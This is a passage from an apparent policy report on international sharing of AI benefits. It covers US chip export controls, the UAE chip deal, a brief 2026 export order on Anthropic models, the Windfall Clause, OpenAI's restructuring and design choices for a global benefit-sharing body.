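Second-tier governments disliked their rank, but under the framework they at least knew in advance what they could buy. Industry, partners and allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. In July 2026 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In November the bureau formally repealed most of the framework.

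Chip sales to many countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, still need no licence, so lack of money limits buyers there more than export controls do. Where the department does require a licence, buyers can no longer use published tiers to judge what to expect.

### The chips that China turned away

China regained some access to advanced American chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though no longer its best, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (Pillsbury, 2026). In January 2026 a new rule replaced the usual refusal of export applications with a review of each one. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers also had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

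These terms brought in revenue and kept American companies ahead, but they depended on Beijing's cooperation. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. That is at least 600 times the number of GPUs African researchers are thought to have for training models.

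Chinese companies wanted those chips, but their government apparently decided that relying on a rival's permission would be worse in the long run than going without them, even while demand for computing power was growing. Poorer countries have the same reason to worry about dependence, but they have no chip industry to protect or fall back on.

### The rules since November 2026

A Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting American chips in another country's data centre. Since 19 November 2026, exporters anywhere in the world have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores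 about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS (2026) says the change brings remote access into line with the rules on physical shipments.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips ending up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson cites reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have reached China.

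Political alignment does not explain which countries are on the list. Brazil and Indonesia helped found WAICO, but Singapore was among the first countries to join the American-led Pax Silica.

Companies with American headquarters do not need the new licence in these five countries if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This exemption is a sensible precaution against smuggling if American owners are easier to supervise. It also encourages these countries to rent computing power from American companies instead of owning it, which people who value technological self-determination want to avoid.

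### From aid to export promotion

The most conventional American attempt at benefit sharing began in September 2024, when the State Department launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They pledged $100 million for access to models, computing credits, training and local datasets. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, that would be about $770,000 each. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026 were 24 times the pledge.

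The Trump administration has focused on selling American AI abroad. An executive order of 23 July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program to promote "full-stack" packages of chips, data systems, models, security and cloud services, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025) explains. Groups of companies could apply from April to June 2026. Those the Commerce Department approves will get faster reviews of their export licences and priority for federal credit, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The department itself controls how long those reviews take.

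Companies submitted 78 applications, which the department was still reviewing in July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That number may overstate their interest. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) quotes a Politico report that many of the biggest AI companies doubt the incentives will do much for foreign sales.

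Apart from any subsidy, this is ordinary trade. If an American agency lent a country $100 million for a data centre at 5% interest when private lenders would charge 9%, the subsidy in the first year would be $4 million. Because the country would have bought everything from one group of suppliers, it might find it hard to replace one part later with something cheaper or local.

Pax Silica is a club of governments that want to build AI supply chains less dependent on China, from minerals and energy to chips, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The United States signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India and Kazakhstan have since joined. The European Union signed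 on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan counted 24 signatories in July.

Its results so far include a "Pax Pass" that speeds shipments through the Panama Canal and a manufacturing hub under construction in the Philippines. These could bring jobs and investment to countries that make parts or mine minerals, but they don't give hospitals or universities in member countries any AI to use. Singapore's experience in November also shows that signing does not guarantee access to chips.

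Members also face pressure to align their rules, as critics fear WAICO's members will. At the June summit, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that favors pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see Pax Silica as a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. It adds that the State Department has always described the initiative as more about AI than semiconductors.

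### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The deal with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows how Washington bargains over access to American AI technology. The UAE had lobbied for easier access for years, but earlier administrations feared the technology would leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). G42, the country's state-backed AI company, reportedly had ties to the Chinese firm Huawei.

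During President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the US and the UAE agreed on a framework that included a one-gigawatt data centre, part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Bloomberg's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that G42 would get a fifth of the chips, and an administration official said American cloud companies would own and run the "vast majority".

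The agreement was slow to deliver chips. Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* (2025) reports that the first licences, issued that autumn, excluded G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that this was enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, each with a fiftieth of the planned Abu Dhabi cluster's capacity. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. The department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, and it attached security and reporting requirements. By July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42.

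Then the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the UAE supported them. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department upgraded the UAE's export status. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for the American military operation, the two countries' defence partnership and the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion. The Emirati government, two Emirati AI companies and the subsidiaries of certain American cloud companies can now import AI chips without a licence. According to Semafor, no other Middle Eastern state has this status, not even Israel. Just Security found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments, so the upgrade seems to reflect politics more than a change in the risk of diversion.

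The two Emirati companies' access expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" by then, a phrase the rule does not define, according to Morgan Lewis. Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) reports that by September G42 was in early talks about bringing in an American company as majority shareholder or setting up a new American entity. If this goes ahead, the UAE will have given up control of the company that was supposed to make it an AI power in order to secure its chips.

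Approved companies must still obey the general rules on how buyers use the chips, as Morgan Lewis explain, and these include the November limit on remote access. Just Security therefore overstate how much the department gave away when they call the UAE's new access "near-unfettered" and warn that Chinese companies could now use Emirati data centres remotely. A G42 data centre that rented too much computing power to Chinese companies would need licences for further chips, despite its special status. It is less certain that officials would notice, because G42 no longer has to apply for each shipment.

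Private deals may have helped the UAE get better access. Before the November 2025 approvals, the UAE's national security adviser bought a stake worth half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor, also used the venture's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. In the July rule, the US government promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about it. The timing does not prove that these deals bought better access, and the war could also explain the upgrade. Without published criteria for the upgrade, outsiders have no good way to tell.

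Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become a template for other partners in the Gulf and elsewhere. Few low- and middle-income countries could use it. The UAE offered huge investments, cheap energy and help in a war, and even then it waited more than a year for most of what it had been promised. Its alliance also exposed it to attack. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in March.

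### Eighteen days without two models

Until June 2026, American controls on AI applied mostly to hardware. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered foreigners living there, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone (Fortune, 2026).

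The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The immediate harm to foreign users was probably small. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few schools or clinics can have depended on it, and American customers lost access too. But users abroad learned that a government they do not elect could shut off a model overnight even though the developer wanted to keep serving them, and a better contract with Anthropic would not have prevented this. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the executives Politico interviewed feared that the order would undercut the government's efforts to persuade other countries to buy American AI.

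The risk of a cut-off need not stop a country from using American models. Suppose a health ministry values a service built on the best closed model at 100 a year, and the same service built on an open-weight model on servers it controls at 85. If losing access would cost it 150 in disruption and rebuilding, the closed model is worth 100 − 150p, where p is the chance of a cut-off that year. The ministry should choose the closed model only if p is below 10%. If it keeps a tested open model ready as a substitute, a cut-off might cost it only 30, and it could accept a risk of up to 50%, leaving aside the cost of maintaining the substitute. Revocable access is therefore much less dangerous for countries with engineers who can prepare an alternative, and the poorest countries have the fewest such engineers.

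The American government could do this again. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift in which export controls have spread from chips to cloud services and models. When the bureau repealed the 2025 framework in November, it removed the general control on model parameters, but the government still has the power to write to a single company.

### The dispute over copied models

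Controls on chips and models do not stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, it might send a leading American model a million maths problems and train its own model to reproduce the solutions. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

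American developers have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling their models. Distillation can break the terms a customer agreed to, even though it is a standard technique.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, because the companies do not publish all their training data. Restricting access to American models could slow China considerably if distillation is the main reason Chinese models have improved, but it would achieve little and still inconvenience legitimate users if the developers' own research has mattered more.

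Poorer countries can download Moonshot's open-weight models for free, so if the accusation is right, American research has been reaching them through Chinese companies without payment or permission. Stricter identity checks and limits on heavy use would protect American developers, but could also shut out a Kenyan start-up that cannot easily prove its identity. They might also weaken the Chinese models available to poorer countries.

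### Why Washington prefers deals and clubs

American officials give three main reasons for sharing AI in this way. The first is security, because advanced chips have military uses and the government wants to know who receives them. The second is market share. The International Trade Administration, announcing the call for export packages, spoke of supporting American jobs and building global AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". The third, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, is to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from foreign adversaries.

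A universal body would serve these aims badly. China would be a member, and other governments could outvote the United States, as they did over the UN's scientific panel. Equal rules would also prevent the United States from asking each partner for what it can offer, such as investment from a rich country or military help from a strategically placed one. Separate deals allow this, and the United States can suspend one without ending the others.

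The security argument for export controls is strong for large clusters of advanced chips, but it hardly applies to training courses, language datasets or a few hundred chips for a university. The United States could pay for those through a common fund without helping China's army. It is probably reluctant more because it wants the customers, influence and credit for itself than because of security.

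Critics think the United States gains leverage by combining restrictions with sales. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a dual-track strategy in which Washington tightens access to chips while exporting packages of American technology and security standards. Fudan, a Chinese university, has helped promote China's alternative, but the UAE's experience supports the paper's description. The UAE had to invest in the United States to get its first large licences, and G42 may have to become American to keep its access.

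These deals can be worthwhile despite the dependence they create. A government may reasonably prefer excellent technology that it could lose over inferior technology that it owns, especially while open Chinese models provide an alternative. Competition should also discourage Washington from cutting customers off suddenly, because each cut-off gives the next customer a reason to look elsewhere. It did not, however, prevent the order of June 2026. The American AI Exports Program offers exporters cheaper finance and faster licences, but neither would protect a foreign customer from another such order.

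## The Windfall Clause and other claims on AI profits

A company can sign a contract to share its AI profits without waiting for rival powers to agree on a treaty, which may take decades. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) make the most detailed proposal for such a contract in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would make a legally binding promise, before earning any extraordinary profits, to give away a rising share of them if they ever came. The suggested threshold for a "windfall" is roughly 1% of gross world product in annual profits. Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year.

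### How the payments rise

The illustrative schedule works like income tax bands, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its band. The example below assumes a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly the current level, and a company whose pre-tax profit is 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate owed on profit in this band | Profit in this band in the example | Payment |
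|---|---|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1%–1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1%–10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| 10%–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $250.8 billion for the year, a little over 10% of its profits. That is more than 80 times the $3 billion target of the proposed UN fund, which could be one of the recipients.

Most of the payment comes from the third band, so the schedule yields much less if several companies divide the market. Suppose four companies each earned 0.5% of gross world product. Their combined profits would still be $2.4 trillion, but each would owe only $4.8 billion, for a total of $19.2 billion. If competition also drove prices down, customers would keep much of the gain and the companies might owe nothing. The Clause is therefore insurance against one company capturing an enormous share of the world's income,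 and would raise little money in most other futures.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should receive the money. An early answer was the Windfall Trust, which the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes as an entity whose assets would belong to all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the income floor. If $250.8 billion were divided equally among everyone alive, each person would get about $31, and China's population would receive some $43 billion in total. If the money went only to people in extreme poverty, whose number Dennis and colleagues put at nearly 700 million, each would get about $360 a year, or roughly a dollar a day, and very little would go to either of the frontier AI states. An American government worried about relative gains would find it much easier to accept paying only the extremely poor.

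### What a leading developer would owe in 2026

Anthropic's accounts suggest how far off these payments are. The company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four quarters like the second would produce about $3.9 billion in operating profit, but no payment is due under the schedule until annual profits pass $120 billion. Even if Anthropic had no costs, a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be only $68 billion.

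An established technology company with other large businesses could reach the first threshold much sooner, but it would pay little. On profits of $200 billion, it would owe 1% of the $80 billion above that threshold, or $800 million.

Profit may also be the wrong thing to measure. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes had risen in value. Accounting rules count that increase as a cost, although it made the company's investors richer. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a version of the Clause based on a company's market value, which would capture some of this wealth, though a company might have to pay in a year without profits. A levy on revenue would also start earlier. At 3%, it would have raised $510 million from Anthropic's third quarter.

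The quarter's costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without these charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit. The company was therefore already bearing a large charitable cost when the Clause would have required nothing, although a matching programme does not guarantee low- and middle-income countries anything.

### Why an early promise is cheap

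O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a board put off by the prospect of paying hundreds of billions of dollars should consider what the promise costs on the day it signs. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting at 10% a year for the wait and multiplying by the 1% chance, they put the cost at about $649 million, around 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

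Their calculation reduces each year's value by 10%, whereas the usual method divides it by 1.1. The usual method gives about $1.1 billion, which a large company could still afford.

The result depends much more on how likely the windfall is and when it would come. If a company today thought it had a 10% chance of owing the same amounts starting in ten years, the promise would cost it about $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this in 2020, when they called the project time-sensitive. Companies that now tell investors they may transform the world economy within a decade can't also treat such profits as a remote possibility. The best time to get the leading developers to sign has probably passed, and none is publicly known to have done so.

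Another drawback is that a promise that costs a company little is usually worth little to the recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that investors discount distant payments heavily but the public need not, and that the promise could calm fears about AI even if no payment ever came due. The first point is sound, since without discounting, a 1% chance of receiving $488 billion in a given year has an expected value of $4.9 billion. But O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that companies should be more willing to sign if they are less likely to earn a windfall. The signatories could therefore be mainly companies that will never have to pay.

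### Shareholders and rivals

Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest. Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are registered, allows them to make charitable gifts of a reasonable size. To judge what is reasonable, its courts have used the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts as a guide, which O'Keefe and colleagues give as 10% of taxable income. The payment in the example above slightly exceeds that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, as it would judge stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. The grant was reasonable because nobody knew in 2005 that the options would become so valuable.

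This argument is persuasive when a company's windfall profits are a remote prospect, but it weakens as they become likely. Some AI companies have more freedom because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors are not bound to serve shareholders' financial interests alone. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance those interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty would make a Windfall Clause easier to defend in court, but it doesn't oblige the company to sign one.

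Chinese company law requires businesses to "bear social responsibilities", and the government encourages corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this promising but stress that none of them is an expert on Chinese law. In practice, a Chinese developer would also need its government's approval, because the state controls large transfers of money abroad.

Competition is a harder obstacle than company law. If two developers are equally promising and one has agreed to give away part of its profits, investors will prefer the other. The disadvantage depends on how much of the company's value investors attribute to possible windfall profits. If the Clause took 10% of any windfall and windfall profits made up 1% of the company's value, signing would lower that value by 0.1%. If they made up half, signing would lower it by 5%, which matters to a company trying to raise tens of billions of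 dollars for chips.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay in shares and give new investors a different class of share with a prior claim on the profits. That would protect new investors, but only by paying them before the intended beneficiaries. Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021) offer a more encouraging reply. In their model of the decision to sign, companies join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw once they learn how capable their rivals are. The closest thing to a real test, however, had a discouraging result.

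### What happened to OpenAI's cap

In 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, created a "capped-profit" company because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Under the terms OpenAI announced, investors and employees could earn a limited return, and the nonprofit would receive anything above the limit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion.

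Competition for capital led OpenAI to drop the cap. In December 2024 it proposed ordinary shares, saying it needed to raise money on "conventional terms like others in this space". In May 2025 the company said the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies", according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) The restructuring was complete by late October. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, Fortune (2025) reports. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got shares worth about $130 billion and a right to more if the company reaches a certain valuation, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

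Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all of it capped at 100 times (the real caps differed between funding rounds). The nonprofit would have received only the returns above $1 trillion. On total returns of $500 billion, it would have received nothing under the cap, while a 26% stake gives it $130 billion. On returns of $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the cap, while the stake gives it $1.3 trillion. The stake is better up to about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI thus replaced most of the public's claim on the extreme outcome that the Windfall Clause was meant for with a claim that has value now.

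A claim with value now is also more credible, because the Foundation already owns the shares and does not have to wait for a much richer company to keep a promise. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, adds that a special share lets the Foundation control OpenAI's board even if it sells its whole 26% stake. It could sell shares to fund grants without losing control, although selling many at once would lower their price.

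The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away little of its wealth. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its grants that year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is 0.025% of its holdings, though it had owned them in this form for only two months. Its giving has since grown quickly, with $1 billion in grants approved over about eight months of 2026 and several hundred million paid out, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It initially committed $25 billion, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

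The Foundation's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it does not reserve any share for poorer countries. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could press OpenAI for concessions during the restructuring because they supervise charities in their states, but no official had the job of pressing for concessions on behalf of people in Kenya or Bangladesh.

### Buying shares for the public

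A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Dennis and colleagues mention an "AI Growth Bond" that would do this internationally. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a similar "Sovereign Automation Fund", which would also give its beneficiaries votes they could not sell.

Such a fund would own shares immediately, without waiting for a windfall, but somebody would have to pay for them. At the valuation implied by Microsoft's stake, 1% of OpenAI cost $5 billion in October 2025, more than the UN's target for its AI fund. A fund that pays the market price receives no gift from the company, and gains only if the shares do better than other investors expected. Companies that are still spending everything they earn on computing may also not pay dividends for a long time.

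O'Keefe and colleagues add that boards commonly use defensive measures to stop anyone from acquiring even 10% to 15% of a company, and that Alphabet's share structure prevents outsiders from having a meaningful say. These are serious objections to a fund designed for control, but they hardly affect one designed for income, which could hold small stakes without votes. The best version for low- and middle-income countries would probably use donated shares, since these countries could not afford to buy many and would lose badly if the shares they bought fell in price.

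### Taxes and the record on aid

Governments can collect far more in tax than companies are likely to volunteer, and a tax applies to every company in the country, so none is put at a disadvantage by signing first. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy than private giving. Their main concern is that a government normally spends its taxes on its own citizens.

Past windfall taxes support this doubt. When oil and gas prices rose sharply, several countries considered taxing energy companies, and Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, notes that the money was meant to ease the burden on consumers. Legislatures have also often passed these taxes after prices had peaked, according to KeyFacts Energy's *Oil Above US$100/bbl Revives Windfall Tax Debate Across Four Continents* (2026). A late tax might be less of a problem for AI if the profits last, but by then the companies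 would have more money for lobbying.

Foreign aid is the most direct evidence of how governments treat promises to share. Most rich countries still miss the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income, which the General Assembly set in 1970. Britain went further than most and wrote the target into law in 2015. It cut its aid to 0.5% in 2021, and in February 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. The law did not prevent either decision, because the only penalty for missing the target was that a minister had to explain why to Parliament. The United States, long the largest donor in dollars, closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025.

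Growth from AI would have to be very large to make up for such aid cuts. If AI added $1 trillion to a country's national income, its aid would rise by $7 billion if it met the UN target of 0.7%, or by $3 billion if it gave 0.3%. A country with an income of $4 trillion that cuts its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% gives $8 billion less, which is more than either increase.

Demands to spend at home would be strongest when AI profits were highest, because the same technology might be putting the country's voters out of work. The Windfall Trust's recent work reflects this concern. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of the Trust's founder and chief executive, describes the Trust as helping governments, institutions and communities prepare for lost jobs, concentrated wealth and a shrinking tax base. This work is broader and more practical than holding assets for all of humanity, but much of it concerns how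 a country shares wealth among its own people.

Aid budgets are an imperfect guide to what companies would do, because a minister can cut aid in one budget, whereas a company that broke a binding contract could be sued. The British example suggests that the penalty for breaking a promise matters more than whether the promise is in law. A Windfall Clause would need a recipient with the right and the money to sue, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay the recipient's legal fees.

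### What the home government could stop

Even if a company wanted to keep its promise, its government could stop it, because no private contract can override a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that an appropriate tax should replace the Clause, so that a company does not pay twice. In the example above, a new American tax of $250.8 billion could then leave the company no worse off and the rest of the world with nothing. To prevent this, they would let an independent body decide whether a tax was international enough to count. Even if that body kept the company's obligation in place, Congress could still tax the same profits.

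A government might also forbid the payment. The United States already uses sanctions to block transfers to particular countries, and its June 2026 order made Anthropic withdraw two models it wanted to keep selling. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise to share globally would protect a company, because other countries would object if one government seized it. Such objections might deter a small host country, but they probably wouldn't stop the United States or China from taking control of a company they considered vital to their security.

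A government may refuse money even when it is meant for the people it rules. Union Minière, a Belgian mining company, made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues recount that the governor declined because he did not want people to notice how large the profits were.

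Companies therefore cannot bypass governments altogether, but a government might have its own reasons to allow the payments. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, proposes offering other countries money, perhaps a percentage of the profits of an AI-linked index, in return for joining safety agreements. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from the University of Oxford, similarly combines redistribution with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Such payments would have political support in Washington that ordinary aid lacks. But they would favour countries that can offer something an AI power needs, and many of the poorest have little to offer.

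The essay suggests easing the commitment problem between a leader and everyone else by placing valuable assets in escrow, where a third party would hold them and release them if the payer broke its promise. If a developer put 2% of its shares in escrow today, recipients would have something to claim even if its government later blocked the cash payments. But the shares would have to be held beyond that government's reach, and an American company's shares exist under American law.

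## Design choices for a global body, compared across the cases

Each of the seven cases provides answers to at least some of the six questions a global body would face, but none is a ready-made model for sharing AI.

| Case | Who belongs | Who decides | Who pays | Who receives | Conditions | Remedy for a broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority | Any state that joins the treaty; China is in, the US is out | Equal votes in the Assembly, blocking chambers in the Council | Members' dues now, mining royalties later | Mainly developing countries, by a formula still under negotiation | Miners need a contract | Members must not recognise rights to minerals taken outside the system |
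| Nuclear agency (IAEA) | Most states, with both superpowers from the start | 35-seat Board without vetoes | Compulsory dues for inspection, voluntary gifts for much of the aid | Countries with approved projects | Civilian use and inspection | The Board can stop aid to a recipient, but cannot make a donor give |
| Pandemic Agreement (not in force) | Any WHO member; the US has left | Governments set the rules, WHO distributes | Manufacturers, in doses | Countries with the greatest health risk and need | Countries share pathogens | WHO can enforce its contracts with companies; governments face no penalty |
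| UN Global Fund for AI (proposal) | All UN members | Donors, UN agencies and recipients; votes undecided | Voluntary donors | Countries with the least AI capacity | Results | None |
| WAICO | Any state the Council approves; China is in, the US is out | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Members' dues and approved gifts | Unspecified | Civilian use, without inspection | None known |
| American AI exports | Customers and partners that Washington accepts | The US government | Mostly the buyers | Countries that can pay or offer something in return | Security rules, sometimes investment | Washington can cut off a customer, who has no similar remedy |
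| Windfall Clause (no known signatories) | Companies that sign | Undecided | Companies with enormous profits | Undecided | None so far | Recipients could sue |

Leading powers tend to keep more of the decisions for themselves when the goods are more valuable. The United States controls every part of its chip exports. The nuclear agency is the only operating body in the table that both leading powers of its day joined, and it cannot order either of them to hand over uranium or technology. The Pandemic Agreement would be an exception because it would make a fifth of a participating company's vaccines available to WHO, but it is not in force and the United States is outside it. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a body meant to include both powers should start with goods that neither is anxious to control.

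### Membership and votes

A universal body has a better claim than a club to set rules for everyone, and it spares poor countries from choosing a side. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) favours open consultation of this kind. It cites as one precedent the UN climate convention, in which every state takes part but richer ones accept heavier duties. The paper also lists high coordination costs among the obstacles. A club would be easier to coordinate, and it could share more sensitive technology because its members' rival would be outside it.

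Rivalry narrows what a universal body can share, because anything open to all members is open to the rival. One remedy is to let every state join but limit which ones receive benefits. A fund for all low- and middle-income countries would still have included China in 2023, when its income per person was slightly below the World Bank's high-income line. A rule against funding any country that hosts a frontier developer would exclude both China and the United States.

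Voting rules involve a similar trade-off between trust and control. Suppose a body has 20 donors and 40 recipients. If each member has one vote, the recipients can spend the donors' money as they like, so the donors will probably give little. If votes follow contributions, a few large donors can decide everything. One compromise is to put donors and recipients in separate chambers and require a majority in both, so that 10 donors or 20 recipients can block a decision.

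Chambers make deadlock more likely, and giving either power its own veto would make it worse. With a veto, China could block a computing centre in the Philippines, and the United States could block one in Pakistan. Governments could limit this problem by voting only on general rules and the budget, and leaving individual grants to an independent panel. Each power could still block a rule that applies to everyone, but could not single out the other's partners.

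*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty whose Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could later admit others. This suits an agreement to restrain AI development, since it would mainly restrain those two countries. A body for sharing AI's benefits with the same council would give recipients no say over what they received.

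### Money and who gets it

Voluntary gifts are the quickest way to start a fund, but they are also the easiest funding for donors to stop. Compulsory dues last longer, but governments accept them mainly for purposes they care about. In the nuclear agency, that has meant inspection more than aid. A levy on AI companies would grow with the industry, but it would need the consent of the companies' home governments or a group of countries willing to charge foreign companies for access to their markets. Those countries would risk retaliation, since the United States has threatened tariffs over other governments' taxes on digital services.

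Donors can overcome free-riding by promising to pay only if the others do, but this works badly between rivals. Suppose the United States and China each pledge $500 million on condition that the other pays. If one withdraws, the fund loses the whole $1 billion, whereas it would lose only half if the pledges were unconditional. A fund should therefore link the pledges of friendly donors to one another but not make either power's pledge depend on the other's.

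A fund's allocation rule can matter as much to a country as the fund's size. Suppose a fund has $100 million for two countries. Country A has 90 million people, 30% of them offline, and Country B has 10 million, 90% of them offline.

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $50 million | $50 million |
| Population | $90 million | $10 million |
| Number of people offline | $75 million | $25 million |

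Equal shares for each country would give each person in Country B nine times as much as each person in Country A. Shares based on population would ignore need. Shares based on the number of people without internet access would reflect both population and need, although they could reward a government that had neglected its network. The fund could also choose among proposed projects, which would let it check that a country had the electricity and engineers to use what it requested. But governments with experienced officials would write the best applications, and the poorest countries have few such officials.

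Rivalry is a reason to allocate money by formula. If officials choose projects one at a time, each power can lobby for its partners, and every grant may look like a favour to one side. A sensible combination would cap each country's funding by formula and release the money for projects that pass a technical review.

### Conditions and broken promises

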